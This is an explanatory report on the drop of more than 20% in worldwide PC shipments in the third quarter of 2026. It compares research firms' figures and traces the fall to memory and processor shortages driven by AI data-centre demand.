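# The fall of over 20% in PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026

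## What the shipment figures count and what they showed

In October 2026, the market-research firms International Data Corporation (IDC), Omdia, Counterpoint Research and Gartner estimated that manufacturers had shipped between 20.1% and 22.4% fewer personal computers (PCs) worldwide in the third quarter (July to September) than in the same months of 2025. All four connected the fall with the rising cost of memory chips, which AI data centres were buying in bulk. IDC also pointed to stock that sellers had built up earlier in the year to get ahead of price rises. Processors had also become scarce and more expensive.

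A PC's processor, or central processing unit (CPU), carries out program instructions. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory, which holds whatever the processor is using and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power. Most PCs store their files and programs on solid-state drives (SSDs), which consist mainly of NAND flash chips. A PC maker that runs short of any of these parts cannot finish the machine.

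### Shipments and purchases

The research firms group PCs by vendor, the company whose brand is on the machine. The five largest vendors are Lenovo, HP, Dell, Apple and Asus. *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) includes notes to IDC's second-quarter figures, which explain that IDC credits a computer to the brand that sells it, even if another company built it. Vendors usually reach the final buyer through distributors and retailers, known as the channel.

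Shipment figures count the PCs that vendors deliver in a given period to distributors, retailers or directly to end users. The trade also calls this sell-in. Sell-through is the number of PCs that end users buy in the period. Over several years the two must be about equal, since PCs don't stay in stock indefinitely, but in a single quarter they can differ widely. The difference is the change in distributors' and retailers' stock.

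A 20% fall in shipments does not measure how much PC purchases fell, because shops can sell stock they received earlier. Suppose shops sell 100 laptops every quarter. If they order 120 in spring because they expect prices to rise, they can order only 80 in summer and sell the 20 left over. Shipments then fall by a third while purchases stay the same. Something similar happened in 2026, although nobody thinks purchases held steady. According to IDC, retailers and distributors were working through PCs in the third quarter that vendors had shipped in the second.

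The same gap can make a single vendor look better or worse than it is. AppleInsider's *Gartner, IDC were both wildly wrong in guessing Apple's Q4 Mac shipments* points out that a company that pushes too much stock onto its retailers looks more successful that quarter than one that manages its stock well. AppleInsider is a site for followers of Apple and had a grievance, but the reasoning holds for any brand.

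The figures also count units rather than revenue. Ubrani and Bouchard reported that in the second quarter of 2026 shipments fell while revenue rose, because vendors raised prices faster than demand dropped. IDC's PC total excludes servers, so those bought for new data centres do not offset the decline.

### Four totals and one percentage

IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) gives the largest shipment total, followed by Omdia (2026), Counterpoint and Gartner. Digitec's *PC market collapses* (2026) reports Counterpoint's preliminary figures, and ITHome's *Gartner 数据：2026Q3 全球 PC 出货量降至 2023 年初以来最低水平* (2026) reprints Gartner's full table.

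| Firm | Q3 2026 (millions) | Q3 2025, as of October 2026 (millions) | Change | Fall in units (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 62.7 | 78.5 | −20.1% | 15.8 |
| Omdia | 58.1 | 73.7 | −21.2% | 15.6 |
| Counterpoint | 57 | about 72 (implied) | −21% | about 15 |
| Gartner | 55.4 | 71.3 | −22.4% | 15.9 |

The highest and lowest totals differ by more than 7 million PCs, which is more than Apple ships in a quarter. But the percentage declines are within 2.3 points of each other, and the drop in units is nearly the same in every count. Splitting the totals by vendor shows where the counts disagree. The IDC column uses the vendor table that IT-Online (2026) printed with IDC's release.

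| Q3 2026 shipments (millions) | IDC | Omdia | Counterpoint | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, HP and Dell together | 32.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Apple | 5.9 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Asus | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| All other vendors | 18.4 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 11.9 |

(Rounding keeps some columns from adding up exactly. Gartner lists Acer separately, at 3.9 million; here it is among the others.)

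IDC and Gartner report nearly the same shipments for the three biggest vendors. IDC counts 6.5 million more PCs from the remaining vendors than Gartner does. These additional PCs, which come from small brands, account for almost nine-tenths of the gap between the two firms' totals.

The published definitions explain at most part of this gap. IDC counts desktops, notebooks and workstations (powerful machines for engineers, film editors and the like) and leaves out tablets, including those with a detachable keyboard. Omdia lists the same three categories and labels its figures "sell-in shipments". Gartner's figures for the third quarter of 2025 covered desktop and laptop PCs that come with Windows, macOS or Chrome OS, and counted "shipments selling into channels" (Gartner, 2025). Read literally, that definition would exclude PCs that small brands sell with Linux or no operating system, while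 IDC's notes set no such condition. None of the notes gives the number of PCs this affects. The rest of the gap presumably comes from estimation, since a few very large companies are easier to track than many regional assemblers.

Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that run Google's Chrome OS, no longer explain the gap between Gartner's and IDC's figures. For years Gartner left them out of its count, while IDC included them. In the third quarter of 2020, when schools were buying Chromebooks in great numbers, IDC reported shipments of 81.3 million PCs and growth of 14.6%, while Gartner reported 71.4 million and growth of 3.6%, according to Display Daily's *Analysts Differ on PC Market Growth & Shares* (2020). By the following autumn Gartner was also counting Chromebooks, as the note under the vendor table in Gartner (2021) shows.

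That episode helps explain why the percentages agree now. Each firm compares its count with its own count of a year earlier, so whatever it leaves out is missing from both. The omission distorts the percentage only if shipments of the missing PCs changed very differently from the rest, as Chromebook shipments did in 2020, when they grew by about 90%. In the first quarter of 2017, differing definitions even led the firms to disagree about whether the market was growing. CIO Dive reported that IDC saw a slight rise and Gartner a fall of 2.4%. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly everything fell together. Combined shipments from Lenovo, HP and Dell fell by about 11.6 million units in the IDC, Omdia and Gartner tables, nearly three-quarters of the total decline in each. The remaining difference comes largely from the small brands, whose shipments fell by 14% in IDC's count and by about 21% in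 Gartner's, with Acer included.

The firms' estimates of the change from the previous quarter agree less well. IDC reports that shipments fell 9.1% from the second quarter, though they normally rise at that time of year, while Counterpoint reports a fall of 13.8%. Omdia's new total is about 11.6% below the 65.7 million that Cyprus Mail's *Global PC market hit by rising costs and delayed demand* (2026) gave for the second quarter.

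### Desktops and notebooks

Omdia also divides its total by type of machine. Shipments of desktops, including desktop workstations, fell 23.5% to 11.7 million. Notebooks, including mobile workstations, fell 20.6% to 46.4 million. Notebooks fell by a smaller percentage, but because they make up four-fifths of the market, they account for about 12 million units of the 15.6 million decline.

Desktop shipments fell more steeply than notebook shipments partly because they had grown faster a year earlier. Omdia (2025) reported growth of 17% for desktops and 4% for notebooks in the third quarter of 2025. As late as the second quarter of 2026, desktop shipments were falling more slowly than notebook shipments, by 1.3% against 4.2%.

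### How the numbers change afterwards

All these totals are estimates that the firms publish within days of the quarter's end and correct later. IDC's *PC Shipments Accelerate in Q3 Signaling Steady Refresh of Existing Installed Base* (2025) put the third quarter of 2025 at 75.9 million PCs, but a year later IDC used 78.5 million for the same quarter. Omdia and Gartner also raised their figures, but by less.

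| Firm | Q3 2025, first figure (millions) | Q3 2025, as of October 2026 (millions) | Fall to Q3 2026 from the first figure | Fall from the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 75.9 | 78.5 | 17.4% | 20.1% |
| Omdia | 72.4 | 73.7 | 19.8% | 21.2% |
| Gartner | 69.9 | 71.3 | 20.8% | 22.4% |

Only Gartner's count would show a fall of more than 20% against the original figures. IDC's would show 17%, but that should not be taken as the true decline, because IDC's revision looks more like a change in coverage than the result of late reporting. The figures for its large vendors hardly moved, while "Others" rose from 18.6 million to 21.4 million. Small brands also account for a large revision to the second quarter of 2025, from 16.3 million in the table that IDC (2025) first published to 19.6 million in the one from July 2026. IDC issued updated definitions for its PC tracker for the first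 quarter of 2026, though whether they caused the revision is not clear. If IDC now counts PCs that it used to miss, the 62.7 million includes them, and only the higher base makes a fair comparison.

Most of Omdia's revision, by contrast, comes from Apple, whose shipments for the third quarter of 2025 Omdia raised from 6.6 million to 7.6 million. Omdia reports that Apple's shipments fell 11.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Measured from the original figure, they would have grown by about 3%.

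The 2026 totals may well change too. If Gartner were to raise its latest count by 2%, as it did the previous one, its reported fall of 22.4% would become 20.8%. IDC has already revised its figures for the second quarter of 2026. In July it reported shipments of 68.2 million PCs, a fall of 4.9%. By October it had revised the fall to 3.8%, and Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026) gives the new total as 69 million.

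Some news reports mix the two versions. Hindustan Times' *PC shipments register sharp decline as buyers hold off* (2026) cites the old figure of 4.9% for the second quarter alongside the 9.1% drop from the second quarter to the third, which IDC calculated from the new total. The drop from the old total would be 8.1%.

Estimates can vary much more for a single vendor than for the whole market. Asus shipped 6.6% fewer PCs than a year earlier according to Omdia, 7% fewer according to Counterpoint, 8.6% fewer according to IDC and 13% fewer according to Gartner. Estimates of its shipments range from 4.7 million to 5.5 million. For HP, all four firms report a decline of about 31%. Among the five largest vendors, Asus had the smallest decline in three of the counts, and Apple had the smallest in Gartner's. A difference of a few percentage points between Apple and Asus is therefore too small to rely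 on, but both clearly declined less than HP.

### The fall beside earlier ones

Omdia calls the decline the sharpest since the first quarter of 2023. ITPro's *Gartner* (2026) reports Gartner's finding that the number of PCs shipped was also the lowest since that quarter.

In the previous slump, shipments fell 19.5% to 68 million in the third quarter of 2022, which Gartner (2022) described as the steepest decline since its records began in the mid-1990s. A year later they fell another 9% to 64.3 million, the eighth quarterly decline in a row according to Gartner (2023). The 55.4 million shipped in the third quarter of 2026 is about 9 million below the 2023 figure and about a third below Gartner's figure of 84.4 million for the third quarter of 2021.

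## How AI data centres left PC makers short of memory

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports estimates by the research firm TrendForce that Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. Their customers include PC vendors, phone makers and the cloud companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The three manufacturers can raise output only so much in a year, so when cloud companies began ordering far more in late 2025, less was left for other buyers and its price rose.

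### What data centres take

Chipmakers build memory on thin silicon discs called wafers, which they later cut into chips. One factory can make several kinds of DRAM. New PCs typically use DDR5 or a low-power relative of it. AI processors need data faster than these can deliver it, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips mounted next to the processor.

A gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer capacity that would otherwise yield about three gigabytes of ordinary DDR5 DRAM, a "3-to-1 trade ratio" according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). The ratio rises with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 Micron put it at more than three, according to a summary by S&P Global (2026).

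If each gigabyte of HBM takes up wafers that could have yielded three gigabytes of DDR5, an AI processor with 288 GB of HBM displaces 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. The number of laptops lost would be lower, because phone and server makers would have bought some of that memory.

Data centres buy ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, because AI processors work alongside CPUs that use it. According to TrendForce's analysis in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), AI companies moved in late 2025 from training models towards running them for users. Cloud companies then started adding general-purpose servers as well as specialised AI machines, and ordered standard server memory in many sizes. Each gigabyte of DDR5 in a server takes at most one gigabyte from PC makers' supply, while a gigabyte of HBM can take three. But a server with 1,024 GB uses as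 much memory as 64 laptops with 16 GB each.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on the company's June 2026 earnings call that the industry would ship more than twice as many bits of memory to data centres in 2026 as in 2024 (Platform Aeronaut, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*). He expected total DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the low to mid 20s in 2026.

Data centres also need SSDs, which store data in NAND flash. TrendForce expects their demand for SSD capacity to grow by more than 80% in 2026, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. NAND and DRAM need different production lines, so HBM does not use up NAND wafers, but both need space in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Mehrotra said that makers had been turning NAND cleanroom space over to DRAM, which limited the growth of NAND supply just as data centres wanted more.

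### Why supply could not catch up

A memory maker can raise output somewhat by moving to a newer manufacturing process that fits more bits on each wafer. Micron says that this yields smaller gains than it used to, and that further growth depends on new factories. These take years to build, partly because of permits, energy supply and a shortage of skilled construction workers. Micron's first new factory in Idaho should produce its first wafers in mid-2027 and the second in 2028, though both will start well below full production. Its New York site, where construction began in January 2026, should add to supply from about 2030.

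So in 2026 buyers were largely competing for what existing factories could make. Even a small shortage could raise prices a lot, because PC makers cannot ship laptops without memory and cloud companies won't leave expensive AI processors idle for lack of it, so both keep bidding until some buyer gives up. In March 2026, Gartner's *Forecast* (Pant, 2026) estimated that DRAM supply would fall 6.3% short of demand that year and that prices would rise 125%. It also forecast that demand for DRAM from phones and PCs, measured in gigabytes, would fall 7% as memory makers moved wafers to server memory.

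Cloud companies were the buyers most willing to pay. According to TrendForce, they accepted higher prices to secure supply, and other buyers would probably have to do the same to keep their allocations. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that memory makers had tightened supply to PC makers. Some PC makers then had to buy at higher prices from module makers, which assemble chips into memory sticks.

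Micron's results support the usual explanation, that memory makers earn more from data centres than from PCs, only for the early months. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, Micron's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 66% in its cloud memory business and 54% in the business that supplies PCs and phones. By the quarter that ended in May 2026, the cloud margin had risen to 83% and the PC and phone margin to 87%. In both quarters Micron shipped fewer bits to PC and phone makers than in the quarter before. These makers seem to have bid prices up until Micron's margins on sales to them were as high as on sales to data centres, and to have bought less at those prices.

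The data-centre business was growing much faster, though. Based on the unit revenues in Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026), PC and phone revenue in the quarter that ended in early September 2026 was 3.5 times the year-earlier figure, cloud memory 3.6 times and the separate "core data center" unit more than 11 times.

The best-known PC product line to be dropped was Crucial, Micron's consumer brand of memory sticks and SSDs. Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* reports that Micron ended it in late 2025 to concentrate on data centres. This affected people who build or upgrade their own machines more directly than it affected Lenovo or HP. Micron still supplies PC makers, and Mynavi News mentions a new SSD that Micron had qualified with a large PC maker.

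### Contracts that run to 2030

A large buyer usually agrees a contract price with a memory maker for a set period, often a quarter. The spot price is what a buyer pays for chips for immediate delivery, and the retail price is what a shop charges for a memory stick or an SSD. PC vendors mostly pay contract prices.

Micron's supply agreements often used to cover one year, with forecasts for the time after that, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. In June 2026 Micron announced 16 agreements, most of them lasting three to five years, that require customers to pay for the agreed quantity even if they no longer want it. They cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over the period. The largest agreements generally cap the price of existing products at its level in the second quarter of 2026, and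 also set a minimum price. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, the minimum price would give Micron a higher gross margin than its best quarter in any earlier boom, when the margin was in the low 60s.

Micron's customers backed its first 16 agreements with $22 billion in deposits and other guarantees. By the end of September, that total had risen to $32 billion and minimum contracted revenue had reached about $150 billion, according to Rooprai in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. Samsung has also signed five-year agreements with five large data-centre customers and is in final talks with five more, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*.

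If one of these contracts caps a cloud company's price, the memory maker can raise prices during a shortage only for other buyers or for quantities outside the agreement. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast this for server memory from the third quarter of 2026. A PC vendor that negotiates each quarter is as exposed to these increases as a server maker without an agreement.

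PC vendors had some protection in 2026. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reports that memory makers were still delivering the volumes they had promised PC makers for the year, even as they moved capacity towards servers, though a promised volume does not guarantee last year's price. TrendForce expects that PC DRAM supply may shrink in 2027, after the 2026 commitments end.

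IDC estimates that multiyear contracts and AI orders together tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity, Mediasat reports. Webtekno's *Telefon Alacaklar Dikkat* adds that the cloud companies' agreements run to 2030 and 2031. Only part of this capacity was taken from PCs, because Micron's agreements include makers of consumer devices and cars, and data centres were already large customers before the boom.

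Other estimates range from a fifth to 70%, mostly because they measure different things:

- Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, counts capacity under agreements of three to five years, whoever the customer is.
- TrendForce says that nearly half of DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter of 2026 come under price ceilings in long-term agreements.
- Pant expected servers of all kinds to take 38% of DRAM bits in 2026 and provide 45% of revenue.
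- IDC expected AI data centres to use 70% of "high-end" DRAM in 2026, according to Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026*. That leaves out the cheaper kinds.
- ITPro mentions a report that put AI's share of all DRAM capacity at a fifth.

The 38% figure is probably the most useful for PC makers, since it covers the whole DRAM supply and counts ordinary servers as well as AI machines. But it dates from March, and server orders have grown since.

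### Prices from late 2025 to late 2026

Memory prices rose faster than TrendForce, which tracks them, had expected. It first forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. At the end of October, its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18–23%, but the actual rise was 45–50%. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast a rise of 55–60% and had raised this to 90–95% by February, as I-Connect007 reports.

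The table shows price changes from one quarter to the next. TrendForce's figures are for contract prices, and those for 2026 are forecasts. The second-quarter figures are IDC's published average price rises, 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND flash. IDC's DRAM average may include HBM.

| Quarter | DRAM | NAND flash | PC and server products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (TrendForce) | +45–50% | +33–38% | |
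| Q1 2026 (TrendForce) | +90–95% | +55–60% | PC DRAM over +100%; data-centre SSDs +53–58% |
| Q2 2026 (IDC) | +47% | +63% | |
| Q3 2026 (TrendForce) | +13–18% | +10–15% | Server DRAM +13–18% |
| Q4 2026 (TrendForce) | +10–15% | +15–20% | Data-centre SSDs rising faster than in Q3; PC SSDs held back |

EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* gives the first-quarter forecast for data-centre SSDs. In January, TrendForce forecast that server DRAM prices would rise by more than 60% in the same quarter and PC SSD prices by more than 40%, and it later raised its forecasts for every category. The January forecast showed PC SSD prices rising more than those of any other NAND product, although demand for PC SSDs was falling. Memory makers were moving capacity to data-centre drives faster than PC makers were cutting their orders.

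PC DRAM prices rose fastest at the start of the year, at least doubling in a single quarter. In the second half, the prices of server and PC products began to diverge. In the fourth quarter PC makers were still buying DRAM eagerly because they expected 2027 to be worse, and this kept its price rising. They bought few SSDs because they still had finished PCs from earlier in the year and had reduced the storage in mainstream models. TrendForce expected price increases to accelerate only for data-centre SSDs.

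Smaller percentage increases still add up because they apply to a price that has already multiplied. Compounding the rises in the table puts DRAM at a little over four times its third-quarter 2025 price in the second quarter of 2026, and at five to six times that price in the fourth quarter. NAND flash reaches four to five times its earlier price. These figures are rough because they combine two firms' methods and several forecasts.

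They do fit Gartner's figure. Its analyst Namrata Banerjee told ITPro that DRAM costs "surged five times year-over-year in the second quarter", which most likely means they reached about five times their level a year earlier. Gartner's comparison starts a quarter earlier than the calculation above, and DRAM prices were already rising in the third quarter of 2025. A rise of about 20% in that quarter would explain the difference. Banerjee was describing costs that PC vendors paid and passed on, so the figure is closest to a contract price.

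Revenue can also be used to estimate how much DRAM prices rose. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%. That would make the average price 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. If shipments grew by about 25%, closer to what Micron expected for the year, it would be 3.8 times as high. Both estimates include HBM, whose prices move less than those of ordinary DRAM.

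ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* cites TrendForce for a much steeper rise in DRAM contract prices, of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is close to TrendForce's own forecast of 15–20% with HBM included. The third-quarter figure is harder to believe as an average for all buyers, because DRAM revenue grew by only 24.5% that quarter and shipments did not fall.

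Shop prices rose even more sharply. Tom's Hardware reports rises of up to 500%, and prices of up to $3,399 for 128 GB of DDR5. Someone building a PC at home may pay that much, but shop prices are a poor guide to what Dell pays. Spot prices have started to fall, and iXBT's *Выручка производителей памяти NAND подскочила до рекордных 86 миллиардов долларов* reports a drop of about 20% in November 2026. That drop came too late to help PC makers in the third quarter, and contract prices tend to follow spot prices with a delay.

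### Was it only AI?

The timing fits the AI explanation well. Memory contract prices rose sharply when cloud companies increased their orders, and kept rising through 2026 while demand for PCs and phones weakened. A shortage caused by consumer demand should have eased as that demand fell. Several other factors also made the shortage worse.

One reason for the shortage was the slump that came before it. UDN's *DRAM 第4季漲價風暴將起 合約價估季增逾五成、CSP 帶頭喊買* reports TrendForce's view in November 2025 that memory had become a seller's market within a year or two of makers cutting prices to clear excess stock. Memory makers had little inventory left and were using contract prices to make up for several poor years. Lichtenberg describes a cycle in which high memory prices lead makers to build too much, prices collapse and investment stops. A factory takes years to build, so one that a maker decided against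 during the slump could not produce chips in 2026. That probably left the industry less able to meet a surge in orders, though how much less is hard to say.

Memory makers may also have held back output to keep prices high. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), from the end of December, describes "strict output control". TrendForce's *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) had already listed "profit-first supplier strategies" alongside AI demand as a cause of the coming price rises. There is good evidence of this for older, cheaper kinds of DRAM. In July 2026, TrendForce attributed rising prices for the memory in televisions and set-top boxes partly to production cuts by the leading makers, which were leaving that market.

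The case that makers cut production is much weaker for DRAM as a whole. Total shipments were growing by about a fifth a year, which doesn't fit a general production cut. Micron also kept raising its investment. It planned to spend $18 billion in fiscal 2026, raised that to $20 billion in December 2025, and eventually spent $27.4 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. Most of the further increase planned for 2027 is for construction, largely to provide more cleanroom space from late 2028. High margins gave makers a reason to favour some products over others, but they don't show that makers were leaving factories idle.

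PC makers contributed a little to the shortage themselves. TrendForce found that they shipped more PCs than expected in the fourth quarter of 2025, which led to a widespread shortage of PC DRAM. Even large PC makers with secured supplies ran down their stocks and had to replenish them early in 2026, when prices were rising fastest.

Cloud companies were buying some memory that they couldn't yet use. A shortage of server processors slowed the assembly of new servers in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce noted that DRAM was piling up at American cloud companies as a result. They kept buying because they expected a memory shortage in 2027. Part of the demand from data centres therefore came from fear of a shortage, and such buying can stop suddenly once buyers believe that supply is improving.

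AI demand still best explains why the shortage began and lasted. The earlier slump and memory makers' preference for profitable products help explain why prices rose so far and why cheap consumer memory was affected so badly.

In December 2025 Mehrotra said Micron was "disappointed to be unable to meet demand" in any of its markets, and warned that the lack of memory might reduce PC shipments. By September 2026 Micron was forecasting an even tighter market in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It benefits when customers believe this, because it is negotiating five-year contracts. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, has said that such fears are hype to protect memory makers' margins, and expects new Chinese factories to bring PC prices down in the second half of 2027. Chen also has an interest, since Acer buys memory. Whoever is right about 2027, PC makers in the summer of 2026 were paying several times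 the previous year's price for DRAM.

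## The processor shortage and its effect on PC prices

PC makers began to complain about a lack of processors in early 2026, a few months after memory prices began rising sharply. Intel and AMD, which supply nearly all the processors in Windows PCs, were also getting large orders from AI data centres. But processor prices rose far less than DRAM prices, which had roughly quintupled in a year. Intel's average price for a PC processor in the third quarter was 9% higher than a year earlier, according to its quarterly filing, cited in TechRadar's *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time* (2026). Intel still could not make enough server chips that quarter, but PC makers were cutting their orders.

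### Why AI data centres need more CPUs

AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). CPUs feed data to the accelerators and run everything else. Answering a single chatbot question takes little CPU time. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, may search files, run a program, read the result and then call the model again. The searches and programs run on CPUs, so agents need more CPU time than chatbots for each hour of accelerator time.

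In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* from January 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and its finance chief, Dave Zinsner, described a shift from requests that people type to commands that computers send to each other (Tan and Zinsner, 2026). In their April 2026 comments, Tan added that customers were installing CPUs alongside accelerators in a ratio "moving back towards the CPU". Intel has an interest in this claim because it sells CPUs and few accelerators, but its server orders support it.

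*CPU prices jump 20% since March* (Kundu, 2026) reports that AI systems have typically had one CPU for every eight GPUs, and that newer ones are moving towards one for one. At that ratio, a data centre would need eight times as many CPUs for the same number of GPUs. Total server CPU shipments have risen much less. Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments, found that they were a little over 20% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*, 2026). Only some new AI systems are moving towards one for one, and many servers contain no GPU. Mercury's figure also covers only x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, so it excludes Nvidia's own server CPUs.

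### Why PC chips gave way to server chips

Growth of 20% can still cause a shortage when factories are full, as Intel's were. Tom's Hardware's *Intel hamstrung by supply shortages across its business, including production capacity* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Zinsner blamed the shortage on a lack of capacity for two older manufacturing processes, Intel 10 and Intel 7. Intel uses Intel 7 for its Raptor Lake PC processors, which were still selling well three years after their launch. It also uses Intel 7 for the part of its Xeon 6 server processors that handles input and output, and it cannot ship the processors without that part.

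A server processor can sell for thousands of dollars, while even the best PC chips rarely sell for more than $500 or $600. Intel had no plans to expand Intel 7 production, so it prioritized wafers for server chips over what Zinsner called "entry-level client parts", meaning cheap PC chips. It also announced it would adjust prices.

Intel had started to favour server chips in the third quarter of 2025, but because wafers take months to pass through a factory, the extra chips were not due until late in the first quarter of 2026. Intel had already used up its spare stock, so Tan and Zinsner expected Intel's own shortage to be worst in the first quarter. Where it could, Intel kept its own wafers for server chips and bought more wafers from outside for PC chips.

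AMD has no factories and orders its chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, as do Nvidia and many others. According to Kundu, new products from AMD, Intel and Nvidia were competing for TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines. That affected future PC chips more than current ones, because most of the Ryzen PC processors AMD was selling in 2026 came, according to Olšan's *Další rána pro trh PC*, from TSMC's older 5- and 4-nanometre lines. But AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November that the company can shift some of its supply between PC and data-centre chips, according to Arab48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي"* (2026).

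In the first quarter of 2026, Intel shipped over 10% fewer processors than a year earlier and AMD shipped nearly 17% more, according to Mercury figures in HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record X86 CPU Market Share As Intel Supply Stalls* (2026). AMD's share rose from 24.4% to 30%, which implies that the two companies' combined shipments fell by about 5% and that AMD replaced only some of the chips Intel couldn't make. These figures are at odds with the suggestion in Sims's *It's not just memory anymore* (2026) that Intel's factories partly protected it, while AMD had to compete for capacity.

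### Waiting times and price rises

Most accounts of the shortage among PC makers go back to a report by Nikkei Asia in March 2026. The Hans India's *AI Surge Triggers CPU Shortage, Driving Up PC Costs Worldwide* (2026) summarises it. HP and Dell had seen the gap between the processors they wanted and those they could get widen since late February. Processor prices had gone up several times that year, by 10–15% on average, and some buyers were waiting up to six months. Nearly all of this came from unnamed people in the industry. One named source, Jose Liao of Asus, said that about 30% of the company's AI PCs now used Arm-based processors, up from 20% the year before. (Arm is a rival to x86, and Qualcomm's laptop chips use it.)

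The six-month wait probably applied to server CPUs. Kundu reports waits of up to six months for Intel's server CPUs and 8–12 weeks for AMD's, compared with the one or two weeks that used to be normal for both. Sims cites a server manufacturer as saying that waits had grown from two weeks to several months. None of the three articles gives a separate waiting time for laptop chips.

Intel confirmed that PC makers were short of processors but did not say by how much. In April, Tan and Zinsner said that demand for its PC chips had exceeded supply in the first quarter even though its factories were producing more. They also confirmed "pricing actions" that would apply for the whole second quarter, but gave no percentages. In July 2026, they cited price increases again, along with a shift to more expensive models, as reasons for higher average prices.

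The percentages come mainly from suppliers and the trade press:

| When | Reported change | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | CPUs up 10–15% on average | Unnamed sources, through Nikkei Asia |
| March to April 2026 | PC CPUs up 5–10%, server CPUs up 10–20% | Supply-chain reports; Intel confirms a rise but not its size |
| Second and third quarters of 2026 | AMD server CPUs up 16–17% in two steps | Supply-chain reports of AMD's plans |
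| September or October 2026 | Intel PC CPUs up about 10%, some Panther Lake laptop chips 15–20% | Unnamed sources, through DigiTimes, and the trade press |
| September 2026 | AMD passes on higher wafer costs | AMD, without a percentage |
| October 2026 | Qualcomm processors up 10% | Trade press |

Olšan and Gizchina's *PC Processors Are Getting More Expensive* (2026) disagree about when Intel's autumn price increase began. Olšan, writing in September, cites a report by the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes that it would start in October. Gizchina, writing on October 12, says that Intel had already raised prices in September. DigiTimes's sources did not make clear whether the increase covered boxed processors sold in shops as well as those sold to PC makers.

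Several of these reported increases are probably the same one, so adding them together would count it more than once. The 9% rise in Intel's average price is a better guide to what PC makers paid, though even that may overstate the price rises, since the average also goes up when Intel sells fewer cheap chips. AMD's average price for PC chips hardly seems to have changed. Its revenue from them rose 7% in the third quarter, and its shipments rose by roughly 8%, judging by its market share and the estimated size of the market.

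Processor prices had only a small direct effect on what PCs cost in the third quarter. A 9% increase on a $150 laptop processor adds about $14. An SSD or a set of memory chips whose price has multiplied several times adds far more. Intel's and Qualcomm's autumn increases came too late to affect many of those PCs.

### What Intel and AMD reported for the third quarter

Intel reported on October 29 that its revenue from PC chips had fallen 5% from a year earlier to $8.1 billion, while its data-centre revenue had risen 78% to $7.3 billion (Intel, 2026). It sold 14% fewer PC processors, according to TechRadar. Tan said the company's "immediate priority" was to supply more Xeon server chips.

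Tan and Zinsner blamed memory for the PC slowdown. The Business Times' *Intel plunges after PC slump and supply snags hurt outlook* (2026) quotes an interview in which Tan called memory "one of the main challenges". Clubic's *Intel perd près d'un quart de sa valeur en Bourse* (2026) reports Tan saying that the slowdown had worsened over the previous two months, as PC makers tried to sell their existing machines and ordered fewer chips. Zinsner said the pressure had grown towards the end of the quarter and had changed how customers were buying, according to International Business Times Australia's *Intel Stock Crashes 27% in Worst Day in Decades* (2026). Intel expected the PC market to shrink by 12% in 2026 and 10% in 2027, and its own PC revenue to fall by more than 20% from the third quarter to the fourth.

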